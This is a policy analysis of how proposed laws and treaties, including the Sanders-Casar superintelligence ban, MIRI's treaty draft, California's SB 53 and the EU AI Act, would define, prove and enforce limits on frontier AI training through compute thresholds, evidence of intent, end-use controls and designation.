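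In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by ability. Their summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would punish attempts to circumvent the ban with up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

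The phrase about modification deals with a developer who leaves out the last step. It would apply to the worked case if the initial training had produced a model that needed only the later stage to reach human level. It is less clear whether that modification is "easy". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost around $100 million, so the later training would cost roughly $50 million, which a large company could afford but most universities could not. A researcher facing 20 years in prison would probably keep well away from the boundary, and some harmless or useful work would stop.

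Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponisation as either the intentional use of AI to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to cause it. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and proof may come too late to prevent harm. The capability test is a sensible answer to a developer that denies bad motives, but it brings back the problem regulators started with, since nobody can reliably measure a model's capabilities before it exists.

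### What could prove intent between states?

Companies' own statements are the most accessible evidence. Leahy and Alfour note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have said publicly that they are building superintelligence, and that Alibaba pursues it openly in China. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Such statements would be strong evidence under a law passed tomorrow, but only while companies kept making them. They now attract investors and staff, but a company could stop using the word "superintelligence" once it carried a penalty.

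Training records are harder to falsify. Under the MIRI draft, before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a government would have to report all the code and data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. A related treaty draft, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, would place permanent auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from prohibited research. Keep the Future Human describes "attested training", which would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model.

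These records show what a developer did, but inspectors would have to infer its purpose. They could do so fairly confidently if a "protein model" had been trained on millions of legal contracts. They would struggle with a project that improved training methods for medical models, because the same methods could improve general-purpose models. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that telling benign from dangerous AI work is one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty.

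A secret project would leave inspectors no records. Other governments would have to rely on intelligence, and they would often refuse to reveal how they got it, as they did with the Iranian shipments. A presumption like MIRI's reduces this problem, because a government would only have to prove that a large unauthorised run took place.

Mistakes about intent would be more dangerous than in export control, where a wrong suspicion loses someone a sale. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods had failed. A rival state could use an accusation of intent as a pretext for such an attack. This is a reason to require a measurable violation first, and to use evidence of intent only to decide how seriously to treat that violation.

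Unequal enforcement is a risk even without bad faith. The MIRI draft starts with a council of two members, the United States and China, and gives each a veto over the treaty's technical body. Either country's inspectors could also withhold approval from the other's lawful projects. Other countries would have to follow the rules without a comparable power to block them. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where AI power lies, and it probably makes both countries more likely to join.

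Flexible definitions would make it harder for researchers to know what is legal. Under *Article VIII* in If Anyone Builds It, the treaty's technical staff could change what counts as restricted research and move the line between controlled and banned work. They would need some power like this because a new method could make the old definitions useless. But a doctoral student could not be sure that a three-year project would still be legal when it ended. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations is more predictable, but it makes every new technique illegal at that scale until officials approve it.

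Intent is much easier to prove when it concerns a quantity. SB 53 covers developers that have begun training a model and intend to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the law can apply before a company passes the threshold. A training schedule or a contract for chips can establish that intention, without investigators having to find out why the company wants the model.

### Training as the controlled end use

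Traditional catch-all controls concern how an item is used after delivery, such as a pump going into an enrichment plant. With AI, people may want to prevent the training itself, because the finished model could be stolen or could be impossible to control. The model's later use is also hard to determine, because a user can change what it does by typing a different request, whereas a pump has to be physically moved.

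A rule could treat training itself as the controlled end use. It might require a licence to supply chips or computing power when the supplier knows they will help train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. Officials would then not have to prove that the model would later do harm. The American data centre rule of November 2026 comes close to this approach.

Suppose the developer in the worked case starts training with one cloud company and moves to a second for the rest. The later stage would occupy about 16,000 Nvidia H200 chips for three months, so the second company could hardly overlook it. An order that large from a customer that already has a large finished model is an obvious red flag. If the company asks how much compute went into the model and gets no answer, it is in the same position as the pump manufacturer whose customer was confidential. Officials could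 also send the company a notice, which would remove any doubt about what it knew.

An end-use clause is attractive mainly because it makes suppliers share responsibility for enforcing the threshold, and they have contracts and usage logs that the developer does not control. The clause works poorly if the developer owns its chips, unless the rule also covers a change in how an owner uses them. It also cannot replace the threshold, because suppliers cannot apply the term "frontier training" until someone defines it. Unless the law specifies that later training counts, a second cloud company can repeat the developer's argument that it does not.

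A model's purpose could still decide whether it is exempt. The MIRI draft would let officials authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work they consider safe. A developer might describe a general model as a medical one, a risk that the American exemption for recommender systems shares. But the draft would require the developer to show before training that the purpose was genuine, and to accept oversight.

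Controlling training would also help with models that are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> operations in mid-2025, many of them free to download. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent large amounts of further training because it requires chips that inspectors can find.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

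The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and based much of it on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because its provider offers it for hiring. That approach did not fit a model that can rank applicants, write poems and plan holidays, and whose provider need not specify any of these uses.

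Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which they defined by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many distinct tasks. Intended purpose still matters for products built on a model. For example, a company that offers a general chatbot for screening job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose models have "systemic risk" and therefore the heaviest duties. A model qualifies if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

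Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, and purpose is not one of them. The list includes the model's size, its training data, the compute, cost or energy used in training, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. It also includes the model's reach, which the act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

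If the European threshold were 10<sup>26</sup>, the Commission could designate the model in the worked case based on its strong benchmark results and many users, without deciding whether the later training counted. The same method would work for a distilled model or one whose abilities depend on long computation when it answers. Designation is therefore the most useful of the four backstops for a law that requires testing and reporting.

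It depends on officials knowing which models to look at. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that European regulators have probably assumed there will be only a few leading companies to watch. If many more firms can build strong models with less initial training, the Commission could miss some of them. Caputo therefore expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

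Designation is also open to abuse, as the dispute over the June letter showed. The European version has more safeguards. The criteria are public, and the provider can challenge the decision in court or ask for a reassessment after six months. But the criteria are so broad that two similar models could get different treatment, and giving reasons and hearing appeals takes longer than sending a letter. California gave officials less discretion. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

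Designating a model after its release is too late for a treaty meant to prevent that model from existing. The MIRI draft therefore lets the technical body pause a monitored training run that shows worrying abilities. Its director-general could also lower the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. Because the lower thresholds would apply to everyone, it would be harder to single out one company, but an official could still choose a figure with one project in mind.

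That emergency change would last thirty days. The director-general would need the council's approval to extend it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. If an American or Chinese company were training just below the old limit, its government alone could veto the extension and let the lower limit lapse.
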